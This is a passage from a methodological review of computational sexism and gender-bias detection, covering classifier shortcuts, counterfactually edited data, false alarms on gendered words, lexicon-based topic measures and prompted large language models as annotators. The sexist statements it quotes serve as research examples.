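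Testing on sentences that people wrote avoids the problem of GPT-3.5's habits. Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025), in *Measuring Politicians’ Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis*, tested measures of agency and communion on interviews, speeches and social media posts by 46 leading German politicians. In their comparison, large language models given written instructions did better than the classifiers trained for the task.

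## Testing a classifier beyond its training data, and what it gets wrong

Classifiers usually score best on texts from the same source as their training data. These scores can mislead because anything that distinguishes the biased texts in that source, even a topic or someone's name, also helps on the test. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, tested sexism classifiers on two harder sets of texts: statements from psychologists' questionnaires about sexism, and sexist tweets that people had edited to remove the sexism.

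### What sexism scales measure

People taking a sexism scale rate how far they agree with statements like "Men are better leaders than women," rather than describing themselves as they do in Bem's inventory. Samory and colleagues collected 941 statements from 29 scales published between 1936 and 2015. They dropped 72 duplicates and another 105 statements, mostly because these made sense only in one country or culture or for readers of one gender. That left 764 statements, of which 536 are sexist and 228 express the opposite view.

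The scales use different definitions of sexism. Older ones measure views on the proper roles of men and women, while the Modern Sexism Scale of 1995 measures subtler attitudes, such as denying that discrimination continues. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, which Peter Glick and Susan Fiske published in 1996, divides sexism into two kinds. Hostile sexism is open antipathy towards women. Benevolent sexism is positive in tone, but it portrays women as pure and in need of men's protection, and so as less capable. Glick and Fiske call the combination "ambivalent" because the same person can hold both attitudes.

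From seven of the scales, Samory and colleagues derived a codebook with four kinds of sexist content.

| Kind of content | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural expectations | Prescribes how women or men should behave | "Girls shouldn't be allowed to be commentators for football games" |
| Stereotypes and comparisons | Describes supposed differences between them | "Men are better leaders than women" |
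| Endorsement of inequality | Admits that inequality exists and defends it | "I think the whole equality thing is getting out of hand" |
| Denial of inequality, rejection of feminism | Claims that inequality is over, or attacks feminism | "forget this poison of victimhood known as feminism" |

Questionnaire items are politely worded, so a codebook based on them alone would not cover plain insults. The researchers added a separate label for sexist phrasing and counted a text as sexist if either its content or its phrasing was sexist.

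Five crowdworkers, who had passed a short test on the codebook, then judged each of the 764 statements. The majority judgment matched the scales on 743 (97%). Most of the 21 exceptions expressed benevolent sexism or sexism against men, so people overlook these kinds too.

### Old labels under a new codebook

The same procedure gave very different results on tweets that earlier researchers had labelled. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy collected one set with keywords in 2016, and its sexist tweets are mostly hostile. Akshita Jha and Radhika Mamidi added benevolently sexist tweets in 2017, using phrases and hashtags they considered typical. Samory and colleagues also collected a new set by searching for "call me sexist, but". They deleted that phrase before labelling because, in a pilot study, it had made annotators more likely to judge the rest of the tweet sexist.

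| Tweets | Number relabelled | Judged sexist |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier label "benevolent sexism" | 678 | 183 (27%) |
| Earlier label "hostile sexism" | 678 | 278 (41%) |
| Earlier label "neither sexist nor racist" | 678 | 8 (1%) |
| "Call me sexist, but" | 1,280 | 773 (60%) |

Many of the tweets labelled "hostile" were nasty but not sexist. One wished for a woman called Kat, who was on television at the time, to be hit by a bus, which had nothing to do with her sex. A tweet mocking the hashtag #adaywithoutwomen was labelled "benevolent", apparently because the hashtag sounded like praise for women.

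Samory and colleagues conclude that most of the tweets in the two sets were mislabeled. That is a little strong, since the earlier researchers used different definitions. The new procedure was also strict, because at least three of the five raters had to find a tweet sexist, and raters could answer that they couldn't tell without context. But a classifier trained on the old labels probably learned to detect rudeness and certain hashtags along with sexism.

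### Editing the sexism out

For the second test, crowdworkers edited sexist texts to make them harmless, changing as little as possible. For example, a worker could edit "women are usually not as smart as men" by deleting "not" or changing "smart" to "tall". The workers produced about 2,250 edited texts. Other workers checked these, and the researchers discarded the 2.3% that still seemed sexist. Each edit cost 20 cents and each of the five labels used to check it cost 6 cents, for a total of 50 cents per checked example.

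Half of the texts in the original test sets were sexist. The edited versions kept that half and replaced the non-sexist half with edited texts. A logistic regression trained on the earlier tweets with their new labels had a macro F1 of about 90% on the original test set and below 70% on the edited one.

The sexist texts were the same in both tests, so the extra errors must be false alarms. For a rough estimate, suppose the classifier caught 90% of the sexist tweets in both tests. It would then have flagged about 10% of the original harmless tweets but nearly half of the edited ones. This is a stress test, and ordinary collections contain few texts that are one word away from sexism. Still, a classifier that had learned what made the originals sexist would have made far fewer of these errors.

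Two simple methods help explain the result. The first flags any text containing a word that refers to gender by definition, such as "mother" or "waitress". On the earlier tweets with their old labels, this method reached a macro F1 of 73%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Most of the tweets labelled non-sexist were about other subjects, so a program could do fairly well just by detecting whether a tweet was about men or women.

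The second was the toxicity score from Perspective, a tool by Google and its sister company Jigsaw that moderators use to find rude or disrespectful comments. It did worst of all the methods on the social media datasets, even with the best cut-off. Because the score measures rudeness, sexist tweets in the "benevolent" set scored lower than non-sexist tweets in the "hostile" set. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) reports the same weakness. A tweet telling the actress Amber Heard "I had to translate to really understand where you're coming from" scored only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the researchers read it as an attack on her.

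### A lexicon that nobody wrote

The logistic regression's weights show what it learned from the earlier tweets. A positive weight makes the label "sexist" more likely. Samory and colleagues published only the five strongest words in each direction, so some entries below are limits on a weight rather than exact values.

| Word | Trained on original tweets | Trained with edited tweets as well |
|---|---|---|
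| "girl" | 2.94 | 3.28 |
| "man" | 2.05 | 2.80 |
| "women" | 1.80 or less | 3.19 |
| "rt" (marks a retweet) | 2.89 | 1.63 or less |
| "kat" | −1.07 | −0.89 or weaker |
| "people" | −1.11 | −1.77 |

The weights for "rt" and "kat" reflect how people collected the data. Retweets happened to be common among the sexist tweets, and tweets about Kat were often abusive without being sexist. Neither word has anything to do with sexism, and a person compiling a lexicon would never have listed "kat" as evidence that a text is not sexist. The classifier's word weights were in effect a lexicon that nobody had checked.

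Replacing half of the non-sexist training examples with edited tweets partly fixed this without changing the amount of training data. "Rt" and "kat" dropped out of the top five. Performance on edited texts improved or stayed the same, depending on the model and data. The classifiers also found 1 to 10% more of the original sexist texts and did no worse on the original tests.

Samory and colleagues consider the new weights more sensible. However, the weights on "girl", "man" and "women" also went up, probably because replacing "women" with "people" is one of the easiest ways to make a sexist sentence harmless. The edited examples then contain "people", "person" and "kid" where the sexist ones contain gendered words, and the classifier learns to rely on that difference. The hidden lexicon lost some absurd entries but became more like the crude gender-word rule.

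BERT was the best type of model on average, but it also did poorly on the questionnaire statements. Trained on a mixture of all the datasets, it had a macro F1 of 0.60 on them, even though the mixture included statements from the same questionnaires. Training with edited examples raised this to 0.63. A logistic regression trained on the earlier tweets with their old labels reached only 0.42. The statements are hard to classify partly because academics wrote them in a neutral tone that is rare on Twitter. But the best classifier trained and tested only on questionnaire statements scored 0.72, so style can't be the whole explanation.

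BERT erred most often on texts that human raters disagreed about, tweets from the "benevolent" set, and texts that defended inequality. In these cases, a reader has to work out what the text implies.

### False alarms on words for women

If sexist texts in the training data mention women more often than other texts do, a classifier may treat any mention of women as evidence of sexism. *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018) gives "You are a good woman" as an example of a sentence that such models are likely to classify as sexist.

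In *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019) trained a neural network on 4,000 tweets and tested it on 1,000 more from the same collection. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for the best team in an earlier competition. They then wrote sentence templates and filled them with twelve words for women, producing 1,464 test sentences. Half were misogynous ("filthy" women, women who "should be killed") and half were not ("amazing" women, women who "should be protected"). Every word for women appeared in the same contexts, so the word itself didn't help distinguish the two halves. The AUC fell from 0.72 on the tweets to 0.63 on the template sentences.

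Some of this drop may come from the artificial style of the templates. The labels are also debatable, because the idea that women should be protected is central to benevolent sexism.

To reduce the false alarms, Nozza and colleagues added harmless tweets containing the overused words until those words were no more common in misogynous tweets than in the rest. The version that also accounted for tweet length raised the AUC on the templates only from 0.634 to 0.644 and lowered the AUC on ordinary tweets from 0.717 to 0.700. The false alarm rates for the different words became more alike, and a measure of their differences fell from 17.5 to 8.8. Adding randomly chosen tweets reduced it to 12.2, which is more than half of the same improvement. The corrected classifiers also missed more of the misogynous sentences.

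Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), some of whom had earlier introduced the edited tweets, checked whether training on them made false alarms worse in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. They tested classifiers only on texts with gendered words, using 2,224 from the EXIST competition and 509 from HateCheck, a set of short sentences designed to be difficult for hate speech detectors.

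| Test and classifier | Training data | Harmless texts flagged | Sexist texts missed | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIST, BERT | Original | 16% | 64% | 0.57 |
| EXIST, BERT | With edited texts | 37% | 33% | 0.65 |
| EXIST, logistic regression | Original | 19% | 71% | 0.51 |
| EXIST, logistic regression | With edited texts | 29% | 56% | 0.56 |
| HateCheck, BERT | Original | 32% | 57% | 0.49 |
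| HateCheck, BERT | With edited texts | 49% | 41% | 0.53 |
| HateCheck, logistic regression | Original | 32% | 65% | 0.44 |
| HateCheck, logistic regression | With edited texts | 60% | 32% | 0.53 |

Training with edited texts raised macro F1 every time, but it also raised the false alarm rate. On the EXIST texts, BERT improved overall, because its miss rate fell by 31 points while its false alarm rate rose by only 21. On HateCheck, BERT flagged more of both the sexist and the harmless sentences. After the training it flagged 59% of the sexist sentences and 49% of the harmless ones, a gap of 10 points compared with 11 before, so its higher F1 there doesn't mean it had become better at telling them apart.

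False alarms reduce precision more when sexism is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 texts with gendered words are sexist. If the BERT classifier trained with edited texts had the same error rates as on EXIST, it would flag about 34 of the 50 sexist texts and about 350 of the other 950, so its precision would be roughly 9%.

Sen and colleagues also compared types of edit and found that training on edits to the gendered words produced the most false alarms on HateCheck. Other edits, such as inserting a negation, leave "women" in the harmless version, so the classifier has to use the rest of the sentence. Training on both types together reduced the false alarms. This suggests asking the workers who write edited examples to keep the gendered words wherever possible.

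### Reports of sexism

Women who describe sexism often repeat the sexist words. Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues (2020), in *He said “who’s gonna take care of your children when you are at ACL?”*, labelled 11,834 French tweets to separate such reports from sexist statements. They found sexist content in 4,047 tweets, and 80% of those were reports or denunciations. If a moderator used even a perfect detector of sexist content to delete tweets from this collection, four in five of the deleted tweets would be reports or denunciations. The share is unusually high because the researchers searched for hashtags such as #balancetonporc, a French counterpart of #MeToo, but wrongful deletion would also do the most harm in those conversations.

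Chiril and colleagues trained BERT to label tweets as sexist, report or not sexist. It found 70% of the reports but only 39% of the sexist tweets, and 53% of the tweets it called sexist really were. The test data contained 188 sexist tweets and 663 reports, so the classifier must have called about 139 tweets sexist, about 65 of them wrongly. Even if all 65 were reports, it made the most harmful error, mistaking a report for sexism, on only about 10% of the reports. Giving reports their own label thus seems to prevent this error for most of them, but the classifier then misses many sexist tweets, probably partly because the training data contained only 637 of them.

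A two-step version first looked for any sexist content and then separated reports from the rest. This raised the overall F1 from 0.66 to 0.72. Both versions had trouble with irony and with reports that contained no quotation marks or verbs like "said".

One of the most useful changes was to replace words for public places, such as "metro", "street" and "office", with a single location tag. The tag is a good clue in this collection because reports often mention where something happened. It is still a shortcut like "kat", though a more reasonable one, and it might lead the classifier to mistake a sexist tweet about women on the metro for a report.

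### New platforms, periods and slang

The word weights a classifier learns go out of date just as a written lexicon does, but less visibly. Kat's name, for example, was informative only while people were tweeting about her programme. A classifier also can't have a useful weight for slang that didn't exist when it was trained. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) addresses this by retrieving Wiktionary definitions of online slang, such as the insult "roastie", and giving them to a prompted language model along with the text. This can add new vocabulary without retraining, but only if the dictionary entry already exists.

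BERT trained on the original tweets of Samory and colleagues missed 64% of the sexist texts in EXIST. Different labelling contributed to this along with the change of source, since EXIST defines sexism more broadly and also counts texts that report it. A drop in performance between two datasets often reflects both a change in the language and a change in what the label means, and only relabelling the new texts with the old codebook can separate the two.

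More recent models do better when the training and test data match, as they did for the tweets in the 2025 EXIST competition, where the best F1 for the sexist class was 0.82. That score is good evidence of progress on that task, but much weaker evidence of performance on a new forum or the slang of 2026. The older error rates above are also not a reliable guide to current models, which may rely less on shortcuts. Nozza and colleagues and Samory and colleagues published their test texts, so anyone using a current model can rerun these tests with little effort.

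The form of bias can also vary with the people discussed. Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, trained models on Facebook comments to guess whether the person addressed was a woman. For actresses, athletes and other celebrities, the words that most influenced the models' guesses concerned appearance and love, such as "beautiful" and "amore". For members of the US Congress, the words were more mixed and included "force" and "family". A classifier trained to detect bias in comments to actresses might therefore miss a remark that a congresswoman is weak.

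Applying a classifier to another language is harder. A bag-of-words model trained on English has no weights for French words. Multilingual models can represent both languages, and Chiril and colleagues used one, but they trained it on labeled French text. Their study therefore shows that the method works in French, but not that a classifier trained on English would.

### When the stereotype gets into the measure

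Kerkhof and Reich (2023), in *Gender Stereotypes in User-Generated Content*, raise an objection to classifiers that applies when researchers compare how texts portray men and women, rather than when they judge single texts. They wanted to know whether commenters on the German news site *Spiegel Online* associated women with family and men with work, and whether this had changed between 2010 and 2018. If researchers train a topic classifier on a labelled sample of comments, and the labelled comments about women often concern family, the classifier can learn to treat a mention of a woman as a sign of the topic "family". It would then apply the old association to comments from every later year.

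A made-up example shows how. Suppose that 20% of the training comments about women concern family, compared with 10% of those about men. If the other words in a comment are equally informative for both genders, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of "family" = (odds of "family" for that gender in training) × L

Here L is how many times more common those other words are in comments about family than in other comments. For a comment with L = 5, the odds are 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 (a probability of 0.56) if it is about a woman and 0.11 × 5 ≈ 0.56 (a probability of 0.36) if it is about a man. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labels the comment "family" only if it is about a woman. If commenters later start discussing family equally often for men and women, the classifier will still label more of the comments about women as "family".

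Using gender in this way makes the classifier more accurate on comments like those in its training data, so it would score higher on an ordinary accuracy test. This use of gender is a problem only when researchers are studying the association between gender and topic.

Kerkhof and Reich therefore started from a lexicon. They took the German LIWC lists for work, money, family, home, body and sexuality, and had two assistants remove ambiguous words. To catch synonyms and misspellings, they converted the remaining words into embeddings and trained a model for each topic on random blends of three words from the same list:

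x = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

The v's are the embeddings of the three words, and the w's are random weights that add up to one. The models learned which region of the embedding space belongs to each topic without using labelled comments. To classify a comment, the program combined the embeddings of its three most important nouns in the same way and checked which topic's region the result fell in. It used separate lists of first names, celebrities and words like "Frau" and "Mann" to determine whether the comment was about a woman or a man.

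Excluding comments about Angela Merkel left 1.16 million comments about men or women. Those about women were about 3 percentage points more likely to concern family or home, a large difference given that only 2.9% of all the comments did. They were also about 3 points less likely to concern work or money, but this difference shrank over the period. The difference for family and home mostly persisted.

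The argument against an ordinary classifier is sound, but Kerkhof and Reich didn't train one for comparison, so they don't show how large the distortion would be. Their own method can have the same problem. The family list includes "mother" and "brother", which reveal a person's gender as well as the topic. "Frau" means both "woman" and "wife", and if it is one of a comment's three most important nouns, it can move the blend towards the family region. The embeddings come from ordinary web text and Wikipedia, so they may place words for women closer to words about family. Kerkhof and Reich acknowledge this last possibility but believe the resulting bias is smaller than a classifier's would be.

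Some evidence supports them. When they applied the same procedure to the news articles under which the comments appeared, the differences between men and women were closer to zero. If "Frau" automatically produced "family", the articles should have shown the pattern too. But articles are much longer than comments, so "Frau" is less likely to be among their top three nouns. Time and space, two topics unrelated to gender, also showed almost no difference, but words for women have no particular connection to either topic that could have caused an error.

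The lexicon method was also uneven at recognising topics, and avoiding one source of bias doesn't help much when the method misses most of a topic. On Wikipedia articles about finance, the average probability for "money" was 0.74, but on articles about human sexuality the probability for "sexual" was only 0.15.

### Masking gender and balancing the data

The simplest way to reduce the leak while keeping the classifier is to replace gendered words and names with neutral ones, both in training and in use. Field and Tsvetkov did this with a list of 66 terms, turning "woman" and "man" into "person" and "husband" and "wife" into "spouse". *Divided by discipline?* (2024), a review of research on detecting sexism and misogyny, describes a similar method that replaced words for women with a general identity tag and didn't reduce accuracy. But masking removes only the words on the list, so "pregnant"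 still reveals a woman, as do the names that Ananya and colleagues' program missed.

Another remedy is to balance the training data. In the example above, a researcher could select comments so that family is the topic of 15% of those about women and 15% of those about men. The odds would then be (0.15 / 0.85) × 5 ≈ 0.88 for both, and the comment would get a probability of 0.47 whether it was about a woman or a man. This removes the direct effect of gender without discarding any words, but the researcher needs to know the gender of the person each training comment is about and have enough labelled comments to select from.

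Field and Tsvetkov tried to find biased comments without using labels for bias, by looking for comments from which a model could confidently guess that the person addressed was a woman. But the model might guess correctly for reasons unrelated to bias. For example, "UR hot!" is an intrusive reply to "I love tennis!" but an invited one to "Do I look ok?" If women ask the second question more often, the model will associate the reply with women, whichever comment it answers.

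To control for this, they first estimated the probability that a woman had written each original post, based on the post itself. This probability is called a propensity score. They paired each woman's post with a man's post that had a similar score, discarded posts without a match, and kept equal numbers of replies to each post in a pair. The remaining original posts gave little indication of their writers' gender.

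Matching can't correct for the traits of particular people. The data had 184,000 comments to nine female tennis players and 29,000 to a single male one, so the word "tennis" predicted that a comment was addressed to a woman. Field and Tsvetkov therefore trained a second network, an adversary, that used the main model's internal representation to predict which individual a comment resembled. They trained the main model to predict gender while making the adversary fail, which pushes the main model towards features that comments to many women share.

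The controls reduced the confounding. Before matching, the words most typical of posts by male and female politicians had association scores of −34.0 and 17.9; afterwards, the strongest scores were −7.7 and 8.5. But US state names still influenced some predictions, so the controls had not removed every clue to individuals' identities.

It is harder to tell whether the remaining signal was bias. Field and Tsvetkov tested the models on 1,604 descriptions of everyday slights, of which 704 concerned gender and the rest concerned race or other traits. Always answering "gender" would give an F1 of 0.61, and always answering "other" would give an accuracy of 56%. With all controls, the model trained on comments to politicians had an F1 of 0.57 and an accuracy of 50%, and the one trained on comments to celebrities had 0.51 and 57%. Field and Tsvetkov compare these results with random guessing and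 call them striking, but both F1 scores are below that of a constant answer, and only the celebrities model has a higher accuracy, by one point. The politicians model had an accuracy of 64% when only the gendered words were masked. The further controls may have removed confounds that happened to help, or much of the bias along with the confounds.

Masking is also unsuitable for some tasks. Replacing "women" with "people" in "Women belong in the kitchen" removes the sexism, so a detector of sexist statements needs to know who the sentence is about. A classifier that only has to recognise the topic of family doesn't need this information. For that kind of task, a researcher can check whether gender affects the classifier's predictions by making a gender-swapped copy of each comment, as Rickman did with care notes, and classifying both versions. If the predicted topic changes for many comments,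 the classifier needs rebalancing or masking before anyone uses it to compare men and women.

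## Prompting a large language model instead of training a classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples what its annotators counted as sexist. A researcher can instead put the definition in a large language model's prompt and skip the training. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) did this for Arabic YouTube comments in *What Majority Labels Hide*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Their prompt contains the definition of sexism they had given their human annotators, a comment, and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". This is a zero-shot prompt. A few-shot prompt also includes some comments with their correct labels.

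The researcher then compares the answers with gold labels, as with any other detector. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends settling the codebook first. To do this, researchers run several models and have people review the texts on which the models disagree, because those texts are most likely to reveal an unclear rule. The paper also recommends dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other.

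In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude labelled hostile sexism in speeches with a kappa of 0.54 against the final human labels, while the two annotators had a kappa of 0.30 with each other. For benevolent sexism, the figures were 0.46 and 0.27. These figures don't show that Claude is more reliable than the annotators. The final labels came after the annotators had resolved their disagreements, so each annotator would probably also agree better with those labels than with the other annotator.

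### Which costs disappear

Prompting mainly saves the cost of training labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga paid annotators £15 an hour, and three people labelled each of the 5,384 training comments and 1,347 test comments. If each person labelled one comment a minute, the training labels would have cost about £4,000 and the test labels about £1,000. Prompting would save nearly all of the £4,000, since it needs only a few labelled examples for the prompt, but it would still require the test labels.

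The fee for using the model depends on the length of the prompt:

fee = number of texts × tokens per text × price per token

Language models process text in word pieces called tokens. If the instructions and one comment together take 200 tokens and the price is $1 per million tokens (both figures are invented), classifying a million comments costs $200. Adding 24 examples of 50 tokens each to every prompt raises the cost to $1,400, and running every prompt three times to average out random variation raises it to $4,200.

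Someone also has to write and test the prompts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that labelling by hand can still be cheaper for a small project. If the provider changes the model, the researcher has to run the test set again.

### Scores beside fine-tuned classifiers

On EDOS, an English sexism dataset, simple prompts did much worse than fine-tuning. *When in Doubt, Consult* (Alajmi and Pergola, 2025) tested GPT-5.2 without examples in the prompt. The DeBERTa scores below come from *Explaining Matters*, which fine-tuned a single model on the same dataset.

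| Macro F1 on EDOS | Sexist or not | Four categories | 11 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, zero-shot | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

GPT-5.2 still did far better than Kirk and colleagues' word-frequency classifier, which had scored 0.49 on the yes-or-no task. On the EXIST 2025 tweets, GPT-5.2's F1 for the sexist class was 0.70, compared with 0.82 for the best competition entry. That entry was also a large language model, a small version of Meta's Llama, but its developers fine-tuned it instead of prompting it (*Mario at EXIST 2025*, 2025).

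The Arabic comments gave a different result.

| Macro F1 on 1,347 Arabic comments | Score |
|---|---|
| Bag-of-words logistic regression | 0.70 |
| AraBERT, fine-tuned | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, zero-shot | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 examples | 0.80 |

GPT-5.6 with a few-shot prompt scored 0.028 higher than AraBERT, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.053. When Bazaid and Zubiaga combined repeated runs into one decision per comment, the interval included zero. This could fairly be called a tie or a very small win for GPT-5.6. They also prompted four smaller models built for Arabic, all of which scored below the bag-of-words classifier.

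Several differences could explain why prompting matched the fine-tuned classifier here but not on EDOS. GPT-5.6 is a newer model, and it had the annotators' definition, whereas Alajmi and Pergola gave GPT-5.2 only basic instructions. The fine-tuned classifier also had fewer examples to learn from, about 4,600 comments compared with 14,000 in EDOS. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so the two results don't establish that newer models now match fine-tuned classifiers on EDOS.

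The fine categories seem to be harder. *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) tested older models on comments from the programming site GitHub and found that zero-shot prompts worked well for neutral comments but poorly for victim blaming and for discrediting women. Annotators choose between neighbouring categories partly by convention, and a short definition conveys less of that convention than thousands of examples do.

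Neither of the two sexism tests included a lexicon. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) did, for the simpler task of labelling search results as biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral. Its lexicon score counts gendered words and treats a document as neutral if the male and female words balance. On one collection, the lexicon's kappa with the human labels was 0.27, while OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.86 with its best prompt. On a second collection, of 893 passages, the lexicon's kappa was 0.39, and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 depending on the prompt. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may do better.

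The task also rewards a loose definition of bias. One passage that the paper counts as biased towards men describes a nine-year-old patient who came to a clinic with "his mother". The lexicon method classified it as neutral because it contains both male and female words. The language model correctly identified the passage as being about a boy, but that doesn't make it unfair to anyone.

There is some evidence that prompted models and people detect the same differences in agentic and communal wording. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used a model to compare 300 pairs of texts, one written for a woman and one for a man. The model rated the women's versions as more communal and the men's as more agentic. Human annotators answered simpler questions, such as which message sounded warmer, and their answers showed differences in the same direction. This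 agreement supports using prompted models to compare groups of texts, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on individual texts.

### How much the prompt matters

Two prompts that mean the same thing can produce different labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt about investors in several ways. Rearranging the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference. Business texts differ from sexist comments, but GPT-4o's range from 0.23 to 0.46 suggests that labels for gender bias are no more stable.

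Results also depend on the examples in the prompt, and adding more doesn't always help. On the 893 passages, GPT-4o's kappa was lower with three examples than with one or none. In *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.87 with five examples, beating the fine-tuned classifiers, but 0.70 with ten. *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (2025) found that predictions depended heavily on which examples the prompt contained. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests, examples raised the score in 35 of 40 comparisons. But when they gave one of their smaller models 24 examples and asked how many of three annotators would call a comment sexist, it answered with a number above three for 958 of the 1,347 comments.

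Giving the model a clear definition helps more reliably than giving it a role to play. Alajmi and Pergola built up a prompt in stages and scored each stage by ICM, which measures agreement with the gold labels (higher is better). Replacing a plain role, such as "linguist", with a detailed expert persona changed the score by −0.01 to 0.04. Adding formal definitions of sexism in the next stage raised it by 0.10 to 0.14. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* also found that explicit rules matter more than roles.

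The definition in the prompt also has to match the one the annotators used. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators had labelled only sexism against women. When the prompt used a definition that covered any gender, the number of comments labelled non-sexist that GPT-5.6 flagged rose from 206 to 238, and many of the extra ones criticised men. These are hardly mistakes by the model, because it followed the definition it was given.

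Researchers can run several equivalent prompts and take the majority label, but *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that this only partly stabilises the result. The paper treats the spread between prompts as measurement error that researchers should report, which seems right, particularly when the finding is a small difference between texts about men and texts about women.

### A lexicon inside the prompt

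Word counting can't determine whether "competitive" describes the candidate or the salary. Including the lexicon in a language model's prompt could in principle make up for this, because the list would show the model which words to check and the model could use the sentence to interpret them. *RAGing Against Misogyny* does something similar with dictionary definitions of slang.

Mousavian and colleagues come close to testing whether naming gendered words in a prompt helps. They prompt the model to consider how often words such as "she" and "he" occur and whether the text treats the genders in a balanced way. But they never ran the prompt without the words, so we can't tell from their scores whether the words helped. Including the words may even have made the results worse by encouraging the model to count. A proper test would run the same model on the same codebook with and without a word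 list like that of Gaucher and colleagues, and separately check the results for texts in which a listed word is harmless.

### Too many flags

GPT-5.6 and AraBERT had similar scores on the Arabic comments but made different mistakes. Across the test sets, false alarms made up 71–86% of GPT-5.6's errors and about half of the fine-tuned models' errors. Bazaid and Zubiaga read the 89 comments that GPT-5.6 wrongly flagged with both prompts and that the fine-tuned models classified correctly. Of these, 35 were religious advice or rules about modesty, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 as not sexist. Another 22 were neutral debates about gender roles, money or law.

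A moderator who wants to follow the judgement of the community that wrote the comments would delete a lot of ordinary religious conversation by relying on GPT-5.6. Some readers would still agree with the model about the modesty rules. The gold labels record what three young Saudis, Egyptians or Moroccans thought, and others might judge the comments differently.

The fine-tuned models had the opposite problem, missing 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 caught. These included sweeping claims about women made within longer stories and statements that a wife's duty is obedience.

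With 24 examples, GPT-5.6 found 89% of the sexist comments and flagged about 27% of the others. If only 5% of comments were sexist and these rates stayed the same, it would flag about 44 of the 50 sexist comments in every 1,000 and roughly 250 harmless ones, a precision of 15%. Precision would probably be higher in practice, because Bazaid and Zubiaga chose videos about gender and deliberately included many suspicious comments, so their harmless comments were harder to classify than most.

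A yes-or-no answer also has no cut-off that researchers can raise to reduce false alarms. They can create a crude cut-off by asking the model how many of three annotators would call the text sexist. Counting two or more predicted votes as sexist raised GPT-5.6's macro F1 slightly, from 0.80 to 0.81.

Older models over-flagged as well. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined twelve English datasets on gender, race and other traits. General-purpose models from 2024 flagged 53–78% of the unbiased texts when prompted, while fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa flagged 20–33%, though the fine-tuned models had the advantage of training on the same twelve datasets. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) reports that models also labelled posts against sexism as sexist, and that longer instructions and examples didn't necessarily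 fix this.

### The same sentence about a different group

Prompted models can also be too lenient when the target is a woman. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current models on HateCheck, using 325 hateful sentence templates that exist in identical form for seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. For each model they calculated

excess miss rate = miss rate for women − average miss rate for the other six groups

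The templates are the same for every group, so only the name of the group can explain a difference. The gap in the share of missed statements was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, or about 27 more missed statements out of 325. It was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash, 1.6 for a third model and negligible for the fourth. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95, so an overall score would not have revealed the problem.

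The models also explained their labels. Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you", but it labelled the same sentence hateful when it named the other groups. In 22 of 30 templates like this, its explanation described the statement about women as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, while its explanation for another group cited that group's protected status. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its answer, so these explanations are weaker evidence than the labels.

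Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected trait, did not close the gap. It also made one model miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention. This is hard to reconcile with how much definitions help in detecting sexism. Perhaps a definition helps a model that lacks the annotators' criteria, but not one that already has them and applies them unevenly.

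HateCheck has no versions of its sentences about men, so it can't show whether labels change when a sentence is about a man instead of a woman. Mousavian and colleagues compared models' accuracy on stereotypes about women and men. GPT-4o was right on 92% of the stereotypes about women and 87% of those about men, while the open model Mixtral was right on 63% and 76%. There were only 120 stereotypes about women and 54 about men, so either difference could be due to chance.

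### Prompted models as helpers

A prompted model can work alongside a trained classifier. Alajmi and Pergola fine-tuned a small Llama model and sent only the comments with uncertain classifications to larger prompted models. These models gave an opinion as each of six personas, including a psychologist, a lawyer and a victim of sexism, then revised each opinion in light of the others. A further prompt summarised the debate and another model made the decision, for a total of 14 responses for each comment sent on.

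The debate raised macro F1 on EDOS from 0.90 to 0.92 on the yes-or-no task, from 0.63 to 0.74 on the four categories and from 0.42 to 0.59 on the 11 types. But more than four-fifths of the last gain came from two rare types with only 32 test comments between them. For condescending explanations, F1 rose from 0.10 to 0.93 on 14 comments, a result that someone should repeat on a larger sample before relying on it. For comments supporting the mistreatment of individual women, F1 fell from 0.41 to 0.19.

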